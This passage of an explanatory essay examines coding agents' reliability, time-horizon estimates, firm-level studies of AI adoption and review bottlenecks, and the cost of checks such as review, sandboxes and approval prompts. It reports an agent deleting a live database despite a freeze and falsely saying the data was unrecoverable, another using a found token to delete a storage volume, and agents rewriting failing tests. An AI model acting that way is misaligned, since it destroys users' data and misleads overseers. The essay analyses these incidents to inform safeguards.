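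Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data for 228 tasks and 26 models determine how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for an AI. The relationship was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a three-minute one. Three of the four 99% figures in the table fall in that range, so a tiny change in an agent's reliability would shift its horizon a long way.

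The flat stretch limits how much a team gains by splitting a short job into smaller pieces. If a three-minute piece is nearly as likely to fail as a 30-minute job, splitting the job into ten pieces makes each one only slightly more reliable and leaves the team with ten results to check. Splitting a two-day job into half-hour pieces should help more, since difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

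A more basic problem with treating failure as random is that it ignores differences between tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the fall in success on longer tasks therefore reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only part of it reflects chance.

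This could also explain the declining failure rate. If some kinds of work are easy for an agent and others nearly impossible, it fails most of the nearly impossible tasks even when they are short. Among very long tasks, nearly all of its successes come from the easy kind, so an additional hour of task length lowers its success rate only slightly. A company that could tell the two kinds apart in advance would get much better results than the curves suggest.

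### A delay or a barrier

On all of these curves, unreliability holds agents back only temporarily. METR has found very similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons and expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow similar trends. *The Half-Life Tax* supports this expectation by reporting that κ doesn't vary with model size, so larger models fail less often but the shape of the curve stays the same. If both patterns hold, agents should become 99% reliable at a job between one and a half and a little over two years after they reach 80%.

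That favours the view that reliability is the limit today, but it isn't a reason to expect people to keep checking this work for decades. The second point applies best to tasks that stay the same size, as an entry-level engineer's small, defined tasks mostly do. A company that delegates longer tasks with each new model may notice no improvement in reliability. If it always delegates tasks at the 80% horizon, a fifth of them will fail every year, even as the models improve.

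One of the curves that METR tried caps every model's success rate at 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. The capped curve predicted unseen results about as well as the ordinary one, so METR's data don't rule out a ceiling. With a 99.5% cap, longer horizons would never produce 99.9% reliability, and companies would have to make up the difference with tests, staged releases and ways to undo changes, as they already do for human engineers.

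### Very large tasks that are cheap to check

Ord's explanation assumes that a mistake ends the attempt. If an agent can notice and repair its mistakes, task length matters much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built an argument on this in spring 2026 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering).

Greenblatt describes a loop in which the agent writes tests and then spends a very long time improving its program against them. If it gets confused or makes a bad decision, a test usually fails and the agent tries something else. He estimated that on 1 March the 50% horizon for tasks of this kind that needed few new ideas was between a month and several years. That was around 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be about four times as long.

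Greenblatt tried this himself on two software projects that he thought would take people three to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. One project came close to matching a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance beforehand, and he also had to remind the agents of their priorities and prompt them to continue when they stopped early.

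Greenblatt forecast that at the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A constant failure rate would produce a far smaller gap. For a 50% horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, Ord's formula gives a 90% horizon of about 300 hours, or seven to eight working weeks. Greenblatt expected agents to finish some enormous projects while still failing one in ten jobs that a person could do in a day or two.

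Easy checking can produce this pattern because it catches only what the tests cover. An agent with a thorough test suite can correct thousands of coding errors, but its tests may all pass even if it stops too early or competently builds the wrong thing. Greenblatt found that poor judgement was the main obstacle on his smaller research projects.

The argument therefore applies to some of an entry-level engineer's tasks more than others. Rewriting the shop's old payment page so that it behaves exactly as before is a good task for an agent, because the team can automatically compare the two versions on millions of past orders. The discount fix is much smaller, but it is less suitable if nobody has decided whether the discount should remain after the page reloads. A company that chose tasks by length alone would give the agent the discount fix instead of the rewrite.

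It also means that an agent's horizon varies with the type of work. Greenblatt thought that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Combined with his factor of 20, this implies that horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on the work that suits agents best than on those internal tasks.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, OpenAI's success rates for unaided research tasks, described earlier, made it possible to test Greenblatt's guess about internal work. The October rates were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for those of four to eight hours. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also said its models do worse on these tasks than on METR's original suite. People disagree about what the difference means.

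Naam thinks the famous charts are wrong. He compares OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons, at 80% success, with horizons he infers for the same models from ECI, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the most advanced models on 1 September, he infers a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

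The larger ratios are probably too high. Naam's 26.7 hours is an inferred horizon at 80% success, but METR's November tests found about the same length at 50%. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, as is usual, METR's 80% horizon would be between five and six hours, or about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is still very large, and it is close to the one in Naam's comparison of matched models.

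OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure. If we take three and six hours as the approximate midpoints of the two ranges (more exactly, 2.8 and 5.7), a curve of METR's type through the October results crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam's figure is therefore plausible, but it relies on extending a curve to tasks much shorter than those behind these two rates.

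The same calculation for March, when the rates were 23% and 13%, gives horizons of about 50 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's. The 80% horizon hardly moved, and rounding in the published percentages could account for all of the change. If that is right, it undermines the idea that high reliability lags ability by a fixed time. But two data points per month can't establish this, especially when the mix of tasks is changing.

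The two kinds of measurement also differ in ways that would make internal horizons shorter even if the agents were equally good at both kinds of work:

- METR times people who are new to the project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 20 minutes might take one of those people two hours, so the same piece of work counts as shorter at OpenAI.
- OpenAI's November rates count a task as a success only if nobody stepped in. For the six months to July, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Total success with help was therefore more than double the unaided rate, and some of the help may have been a single sentence of missing context.
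- METR estimates task lengths mostly from people who finished the work. OpenAI's September analysis estimated them without timing anyone, and an automated classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded.
- METR designs its tasks to be self-contained. Some tasks that researchers assign are probably impossible without information or access that the agent doesn't have.

Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose the agent can't do 15% of its assigned tasks without help, whatever their length. To reach 80% overall, it has to succeed on 94% of the others. With a constant failure rate, this cuts the 80% horizon to just over a quarter of its length. If 20% of tasks are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections to his comparison.

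So the internal figures don't refute METR's, and a ratio of 33 exaggerates how much worse agents are at real work of the same difficulty. But a manager deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised cares about her own tasks, including the badly described ones. For her, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is probably a better guide than METR's best public result of 27 hours, which is about 12 times as long. Greenblatt's factor of two or three looks too small for her purposes.

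Google's figure deserves less weight because Naam's ratio doesn't show how Google timed its tasks or what it counted as success. Google's broader assessment is at least consistent with a short horizon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

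OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing success rates for tasks under half an hour and the reason for each failure. If agents fail a fifth of 15-minute tasks because the request left something out, longer horizons won't help much, and the remedy is better instructions or an agent that asks for the missing information. If the cause is careless mistakes, the delay of a year or two is the better guide.

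## What happened at firms that adopted coding agents

A coding agent that fails at a fifth of its tasks can still be worth having if reviewers stop the bad work and the rest reaches customers. That depends on the reviewers as much as on the agent, so tests of agents alone can't show whether it happens. Economists have begun to study this using the records of companies that bought coding agents.

The most detailed study is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses records from the analytics firm Jellyfish that combine staff lists, GitHub activity, calendars, use of AI coding tools, and entries in Jira, a program teams use to list tasks and mark them finished. These records let Chen and Stratton follow work from the first saved change to its release.

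The results have changed between versions of the paper. The 4 August 2026 version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The 14 November version adds five months of data and covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms (also described in Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI*, 2026). The November results, set out in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), show larger effects.

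### Comparing early and late adopters

Firms that buy coding agents probably differ from firms that don't, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Chen and Stratton compare how each group changed. Suppose two firms each submitted 100 pull requests a week in February, and one adopts agents in March and the other in September. By August, the first submits 140 a week and the second 110. The first firm would probably have gained 10 without agents, as the second did, so Chen and Stratton would attribute the other 30 to agents.

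This method works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption is close to accidental, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others. That is plausible, but a firm might also buy agents at the same time as it reorganises its engineers or starts a big project. The estimated effect of the agents would then include some of the effect of those changes.

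The estimates are also for firms, not individual users. In an earlier analysis of AI assistants, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Under such a definition, a firm where one engineer in ten uses the tool counts the same as one where every engineer does. The effect on someone who uses an agent all day is probably larger than the averages.

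### More code, and a little more finished work

The August review figures in this table come from an AI-written Pipeline Mag article, *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). The paper's abstract confirms their direction but doesn't give their size. The November figures come from Woodruff.

| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
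|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished Jira issues | No significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Press coverage in October drew on the August version, and headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) now look too strong. The November estimate of 13.7% more finished issues is higher than the August data allowed. The newer agents of spring and summer 2026 may explain the difference, but the set of firms also changed, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the newer agents.

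Pass-through is the share of a gain in code written that appears as a gain in finished software. In the November figures, it was about 31% with code measured in lines (13.7 ÷ 44) and 38% with code measured in pull requests. Both estimates are very uncertain. If "borderline" means close to the usual 5% threshold, the true gain in finished issues could be anywhere from zero to about 27%.

One objection is that firms may finish the same number of issues but make each one bigger. Chen and Stratton checked this in August by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. They couldn't measure work that was never recorded as an issue. If an agent finds and fixes a small bug before anyone writes it up, customers benefit but the count of finished issues stays the same.

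Agents still raised output more than earlier AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types. In the August version, those assistants raised lines of code by 12%, saved changes by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in saved changes was statistically significant.

### Where the extra code went

In the November version, according to Woodruff, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for review to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer.

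Reviewers also requested changes on a larger share of pull requests, up from 13% to 25%, according to Pipeline Mag's account of the August version, although the average pull request was no bigger. At those rates, a firm that used to submit 100 pull requests a week would have had 87 approved without changes. With agents, it would submit 123 and have about 92 approved without changes. That is 23% more pull requests, but only about 6% more that needed no changes. Most of the others were presumably approved eventually, after more work by developers and reviewers.

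Woodruff reports that firms spent 22.7% less labour on coding and 43.4% more on review. He concludes that the typical firm responded by "reading harder". But pull requests also rose by 35.7%, so if the labour figures are hours, reviewers spent only about 6% more time on each one (1.434 ÷ 1.357). Reviews took nearly 60% longer from start to finish, so much of the delay was probably time spent waiting for a reviewer to be free, for the author to make corrections, and for the reviewer to come back.

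One of the 21 interviews Chen and Stratton conducted shows how this can happen. A junior engineer worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and the senior reviewed the junior's work about once a week. A pull request submitted on a random day would wait three or four days on average for review. If the senior asked for a correction, the corrected version would wait up to another week, even if the agent made the correction in two minutes. A better agent would save this team a lot of time only if its work no longer needed corrections.

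Firms can't easily add reviewers, because reviewing code well requires knowing it. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code. AI review tools could take over some of the work, and about four in five firms had them. But in the August data, according to Pipeline Mag, these tools wrote only 23.3% of review comments and took part in reviewing about one in nine pull requests.

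Engineers report the same problem. In the November survey by the publisher LeadDev, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. Kerner reports that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from both findings. The first finding fits the Jellyfish records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. The second suggests that reviews may also be slow because reviewers need longer to understand AI-generated code, even when nothing is wrong with it.

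### What happened to jobs

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI. The August version of their paper rules out agents reducing a firm's total staff by more than 2.9%, counted from LinkedIn profiles, or its number of engineers by more than 13.8%, counted from activity on Jellyfish.

The estimates rule out all but a small fall in total staff, but they allow for a large cut in engineers. If engineers made up a quarter of a firm's staff, it could dismiss a tenth of them and reduce its total by only 2.5%, which is consistent with both estimates. The estimates also don't separate junior engineers from senior ones. If a firm stopped hiring graduates, its headcount would stay almost unchanged for a year or two, so data on hiring by age and experience are more useful for studying entry-level jobs.

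The shift from coding to review may be an early sign of pressure on entry-level jobs. Juniors mostly write code, and seniors do most of the reviewing. A firm that needs 23% less coding and 43% more review needs a different mix of juniors and seniors, even if total headcount stays the same.

### Why faster coding may not produce much more software

Chen and Stratton explain their results with a model in which AI affects both the quantity and quality of the code engineers produce. Either effect can make review the bottleneck.

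In a simplified example with invented numbers, a team has 400 working hours a week. Every change must be written and reviewed, and anyone on the team can do either task.

| | Hours to write a change | Hours to review it | Finished changes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Faster writing, same quality | 4 | 2 | 67 |
| Faster writing, worse code | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| Faster writing, much worse code | 4 | 6 | 40 |
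| Instant writing, worse code | 0 | 4 | 100 |

If code quality stays the same, the team moves some people from writing to reviewing and finishes two thirds more work. If quality drops, extra review uses up some or all of the time saved. Once writing takes no time, the team can do more only by reviewing faster.

The remedy for the bottleneck depends on its cause. If reviewers have more to read, a firm can train more of them. But if each change needs more correction, additional reviewers spend much of their time repairing the agent's work. Pipeline Mag quotes the paper as concluding that relief in this case "would require improvements in the technology itself". Pull requests stayed about the same size while change requests nearly doubled, which suggests that code quality is at least part of the problem.

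At the end of the November version, Chen and Stratton simulate the next five years. According to Woodruff, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding does. Over five years, these increases work out to roughly 10% and 35% a year.

The model partly assumes that checking limits coding agents, so the difference is weaker support for that view than it seems. Any model in which software needs both writing and review will predict a plateau when only the writing gets faster. The simulation can help estimate how high the plateau might be, but the result depends on an estimate of finished work that was barely significant. The simulation also doesn't show how review would speed up. Agents might write code that needs less correction, or AI reviewers might become good enough to replace people,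 and these would support different views.

Woodruff worries that a company can shorten its review times by approving changes that nobody understands, instead of helping people understand changes faster. A manager's chart of review times would look the same either way, and the difference may take months to appear. Targets make this more tempting. The company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged, and the easiest way to meet such a goal is to approve more of them.

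### A similar pattern on GitHub

A second study found a much larger increase in code written, but that increase also shrank sharply before release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

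The study, from May 2026, covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended. Developers who had adopted all three produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published only 1.3 times as many releases. Pipeline Mag reports that a later version of the study, covering more than 500,000 developers, found a larger rise in coding activity but the same 30% rise in releases.

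Demirer and colleagues explain this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that the next stage needs. A low value like this means that extra code does little good without extra human effort. With equal weight on the two inputs, a single stage looks like this:

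output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of code, *h* is human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If the code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are.

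These results support the idea that people are the bottleneck, though not necessarily in code review. Many GitHub projects have only one developer and no reviewer, so their releases may be delayed while that person decides what to build or tries out the result. The number of releases also doesn't measure their size. A developer who publishes once a month and now puts twice as much into each release would show no gain.

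Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the extra software, by tracking new apps in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share did not attract even a modest number of users. The data don't show whether people have yet to discover the additional apps or whether the apps are poor, in which case some of the extra code was not worth reviewing.

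Neither explanation applies directly to the online shop, because the study excludes software that companies build for internal use. The shop's discount fix has users as soon as it goes live.

### Inside Anthropic

The firms that develop coding agents report far larger gains. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR estimates that this only about doubles the pace of AI progress.

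| | Code, compared with before | Result, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton (November version) | 1.44 times | 1.14 times as many finished issues |
| Demirer and colleagues (May) | 17.3 times | 1.3 times as many releases |
| Anthropic (third quarter) | Over 45 times | About twice the pace of AI progress, by METR's estimate |

The last row measures something different from the other rows. Its two figures, a 45-fold rise in code and a twofold rise in AI progress, can both be true because progress also depends on computing power, experiments and ideas. If coding were half of the work and became 45 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, the whole would go 1.96 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/45)). Nobody has shown that coding was half the work, though.

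Lines of code also become a worse measure when they take almost no effort to write. An engineer who once wrote a short script to test an idea can now have an agent build ten versions and throw nine away. Those nine don't need careful review and never reach customers.

Anthropic's earlier figures were closer to those of ordinary firms. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes a late 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, who reported a 50% gain in productivity. Pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67%. The growth since then has been very large, and part of it probably reflects how Anthropic organises its work. For example, its Claude Code team lets some changes through without human approval, and engineers who build an agent can fix whatever annoys them about it. Ordinary companies may get some of these advantages as the products improve, but that is harder for a bank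 with thirty-year-old payment software.

### Faulty code or needless checking?

Slow review could mean that reviewers are catching a lot of bad code or wasting time on good code. Woodruff takes the first view and calls the bottleneck "the control doing its job". More pull requests are arriving, and he judges them to be of lower quality, yet customers don't report more bugs. He concludes that reviewers must be catching the additional bad code.

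By contrast, Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents are now good enough that human review is no longer necessary to ensure quality, since agents can serve each of its purposes at lower cost. He calls requiring people to review agent-written code a dead end, because people can't keep up and the arrangement gives no meaningful assurance.

The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. This could mean either that agents wrote worse code and reviewers caught the extra faults, or that agents wrote code as good as people's and the extra review achieved nothing. The bug data does not show which. The result does count against a third explanation, that firms responded to the increase in code by approving it unread and customers suffered. Woodruff had believed this third explanation but withdrew the claim after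 reading the paper.

Even that conclusion needs caution, because a count of reports gives a misspelt label the same weight as a double charge, and the paper has no data on outages. Some faults take months to surface, so the records may not yet include the latest agents' mistakes. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

Other evidence makes it likely that at least some of the code is worse. O'Reilly reports figures from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests companies' code, based on 28 million runs. Activity rose by 59%, but at the median team the number of runs on the main program fell by 7%, and the share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, a five-year low. A reviewer's habits or prejudices can't cause a build to fail. However, an agent may test half-finished work far more often than a person would, which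 would lower the success rate even if the code it finally submits has no faults.

Stricter rules could also explain some of the delay. The junior engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed said the company began requiring senior approval of AI-generated code after such code caused outages. The rule slows every AI-generated change, including the good ones. It may still be sensible because the company can't tell in advance which changes are good, which is the situation the reliability view describes.

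Reviewers may also be rejecting work that is correct but unwanted. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anybody wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, the reviewer is often the first person to ask whether the change is worth having. This could explain some of the rise in change requests, and a more reliable agent would not reduce that part.

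The company data fit the prediction that pull requests pile up when agents improve and checks stay the same. They fit the lack-of-ability view almost as well, because reviewers would also send back more work if agents lacked the skill to do it. The needless-caution view has the least direct support, though waiting for a busy reviewer delays finished work by hours even when the review itself is justified.

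### An experiment that would decide

A company could test how much human review helps by skipping it for some agent-written changes. It would take changes that pass the automatic tests, exclude any that touch payments or customers' data, and send a random half to a human reviewer as usual. The other half would go straight into a staged release that engineers can quickly undo. After three months, the company would compare how many changes in each half had needed a fix or caused an incident.

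The trial needn't be enormous. In the open-source study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, confirmed fixes followed 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.7% to 5.5%, the company would need about 2,100 changes in each half. A large firm could collect these in a few weeks, while a small one would need to pool its results with other firms. If the two halves did equally well, review was adding little on changes of that kind. The result wouldn't apply to the payment page, which the trial left out.

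Companies that don't want to release unreviewed code could learn a good deal from the pull requests their reviewers send back. They would keep the first draft of each one and, once the final version is ready, write tests for how it behaves. If the draft fails those tests, the reviewer probably caught a real fault. If it passes, the reviewer's request concerned style, tidiness or something else customers wouldn't notice at first. Untidy code can still cause problems later, as when an agent leaves an old copy of a discount rule in the mobile checkout, so engineers should judge the drafts that pass separately, without knowing whether an agent or a person wrote them.

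The company could also have the agent repeat each faulty task five times from the original instructions, to separate occasional mistakes from tasks that the agent can't do or lacks the information for. A firm could run this test on a few hundred drafts without changing its review process. Chen and Stratton's records show that reviewers sent back more work, but not which of these problems was the cause.

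## Which checks are worth their cost

Sending back faulty drafts is worth a reviewer's time only if the faults she catches would, on average, have cost more than her reviews. The same comparison applies to any check. It pays for itself when

chance of a defect × share of defects caught × loss from a defect > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain a fault that would cost the online shop $20,000, and a senior engineer's review catches 60% of them. Each review then prevents $240 of losses on average (0.02 × 0.6 × $20,000). If the review takes an hour of her time, which costs $100, it is well worth doing. If a better agent makes such faults in only 0.5% of changes, the review prevents $60 of losses on average and the shop should drop it. The review breaks even at a fault rate of about 0.83%, or one such fault in 120 changes.

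Another check is worth adding only if it costs less than the losses it prevents by catching faults that earlier checks missed. After the first review, 0.8% of changes still contain the fault. A second reviewer who catches 60% of those prevents $96 of losses, slightly less than the second review costs. The actual savings would probably be lower, because two engineers from the same team tend to overlook the same things.

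An average fault rate can also hide which changes need review. If ten changes in a hundred each have a 4% chance of a serious fault and the other ninety each have about a 0.1% chance, the overall rate is about 0.5%, and reviewing everything loses money. But if only the risky ten are reviewed, each review prevents $480 of losses on average. Meta's risk scoring, described earlier, is an attempt to sort changes this way.

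The rule leaves out some costs and benefits. Changes wait longer for a reviewer at firms that have adopted agents, and that delay costs money. Review also spreads knowledge of the program and trains junior engineers. A shop whose reviews each prevent only $60 of losses should still keep them if it values those benefits at more than $40 per review.

### A prototype and a payment system

How much a fault costs depends mostly on where it is. Osmani suggests asking what happens if the code breaks, how long it will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. In the table below, only the loss from a fault varies. The review still costs $100 and catches 60% of faults.

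| | Prototype | Ordinary feature | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a serious fault | $200 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Value of a review if 2% of changes are faulty | $2.40 | $240 | $12,000 |
| Value of a review if 0.5% are faulty | $0.60 | $60 | $3,000 |
| Fault rate at which review breaks even | 83% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 6,000 |

Reviewing changes to the prototype is worthwhile only if at least five in six are faulty, and nobody would use an agent that unreliable. Review is still worthwhile for the payment system even when the agent gets thousands of changes right in a row.

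As agents improve, some work will therefore stop needing review much sooner than other work. Under Ord's constant-failure formula, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, the failure rate on tasks of a fixed size roughly halves every 3.6 months too. An agent that starts with a 2% failure rate would reach the threshold for the ordinary feature in four or five months and the one for the payment system in about two years.

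Osmani warns that teams rarely notice when a prototype turns into a product. The code and the agent may be the same as last month, but a fault does a hundred times as much damage now that customers depend on the program. Teams often keep treating the program as a prototype for a few months too long.

### What each check catches

| Check | Catches | Misses | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Broken behaviour that somebody thought to test | Cases nobody thought of, including many security flaws | Hours to write, almost none to run |
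| Sealed test environment (sandbox) | Damage the agent would do while working | Faults in the code it hands over | Some to set up, then almost none |
| Limited permissions | Actions outside the agent's job | Mistakes within the job | Minutes or hours per project |
| Approval prompts | Actions a person recognises as dangerous | Anything people approve without reading | Seconds each, but possibly many a day |
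| Human review | Wrong, unwanted or untidy changes | Subtle faults, and anything the agent does outside a pull request | Often half an hour or more per change |
| AI review | Many coding errors | Faults that both models overlook, and requirements nobody wrote down | Minutes to sort real findings from false alarms |
| Mathematical proof | Every violation of a stated property | Properties nobody stated | Hours to state the property correctly |
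| Gradual release with rollback | Faults that soon show up in use | Security holes, slow corruption of data, deleted data | Some watching after each release |

Tests take so little human time to run that they are nearly always worth running. They are less dependable when the agent can edit them. Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent may change what the program does and then rewrite the test that fails as a result so that it passes.

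Sandboxes, permissions and gradual release mainly reduce the loss from a fault, which changes the value of every other check. Suppose the shop releases each change to 5% of its customers first. If it notices the $20,000 fault at that stage, the fault costs $1,000, and a review that catches 60% of such faults is worth $12. But some faults will stay hidden until the full release. If half of all such faults do, the average loss is $10,500 and the review is worth $126, which just covers its cost.

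An approval prompt takes little time to answer, but a person who sees two hundred a day will probably stop reading them. The remedy is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need approval for about four.

Human review is the only check in the table that regularly covers whether a change is wanted. It also takes the most time per change, and companies under pressure skip it. Osmani cites March 2026 data from Faros AI, an analytics firm that sells to engineering teams, in which pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted AI. The 60% catch rate in the example is invented. A company could measure its own rate by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many its reviewers find.

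### Three incidents

The best-documented accidents with coding agents involve deleted databases. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose product lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told it not to proceed without his approval. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

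Nothing in the system enforced the freeze, which was only an instruction. An agent that was supposed to be developing a program had permission to change the live database. Afterwards Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones. Replit also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and began building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

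A similar accident happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Its agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent judged that deleting a storage volume would help. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

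At least two checks were missing. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens that cover a single project. Commands sent by a program took effect at once, whereas a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed these arrangements more than the model. He also objected that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere and eventually recovered everything.

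Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now covers commands from programs too. This prevents a repeat of the exact accident, as Abdelwahab writes, but an agent with the same token could still delete a volume that nobody misses for three days, or overwrite the records inside one. Railway promised to make the choice of tokens clearer, but according to that account it had not yet done so.

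Code review would not have prevented either deletion, because the agents acted directly on live data and never submitted a pull request. A company that reviews every line its agent writes can still lose data this way. The checks that would have worked take very little human time. Choosing a token with narrower permissions takes a minute, and delaying deletion by 48 hours means storing the data for two more days.

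Amazon's case is less clear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of the company's March 2026 retail outages kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says only one of the outages involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. By Amazon's account, the missing check was a limit on how much damage one mistake could do.

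Accounts conflict on what changed afterwards. Roytburg, citing CNBC, describes an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers working on 335 critical systems must document each change and get two reviews.

The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial of new approval rules for AI-assisted work if it covers every change to those systems, whether written by a person or an AI. That would be sensible, because the loss from a fault depends on the system, not on who wrote the change. If a fault costs $1 million, the second reviewer from the earlier example is worth $4,800 a change instead of $96.

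Wrong permissions were also part of Amazon's explanation for an earlier disruption, in December 2025, which the Financial Times had linked to Amazon's coding agent Kiro. GeekWire quotes Amazon as blaming a "misconfigured role" and saying the same problem could have occurred with any tool or without one.

### Losses too rare to average

PocketOS got its data back. A company that permanently lost its customers' records might not survive, and the cost rule handles such cases badly.

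It is hard to put a value on a review because nobody knows the probability of a disaster. Suppose one change in 100,000 would destroy the records, at a cost of $50 million. A review that catches 60% of such changes is worth $300 per change. If the true rate is one in a million, it is worth $30. The shop can't tell from its own history which rate is right. After 10,000 changes without a disaster, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in 10,000, and at that rate the review would be worth $9,000 per change.

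The rule also treats one loss of $50 million as equivalent to 100,000 losses of $500, but a small company can survive only the smaller losses. Worse, a company with only $5 million can't lose more than that, however much its customers suffer. The review that is worth $300 to everyone affected is therefore worth only $30 to the company, so a company that follows the rule will skip checks that its customers would want.

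Making losses reversible avoids much of this. A 48-hour delay on deletions works about equally well whether agents go wrong once in a thousand changes or once in a million, so nobody has to estimate the rate. Where an undo is possible, providing one seems a better use of effort than more reading for the rare but serious errors in Brooker's grid. Some losses can't be undone, such as money sent to a thief or leaked private data.

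### Working code that isn't secure

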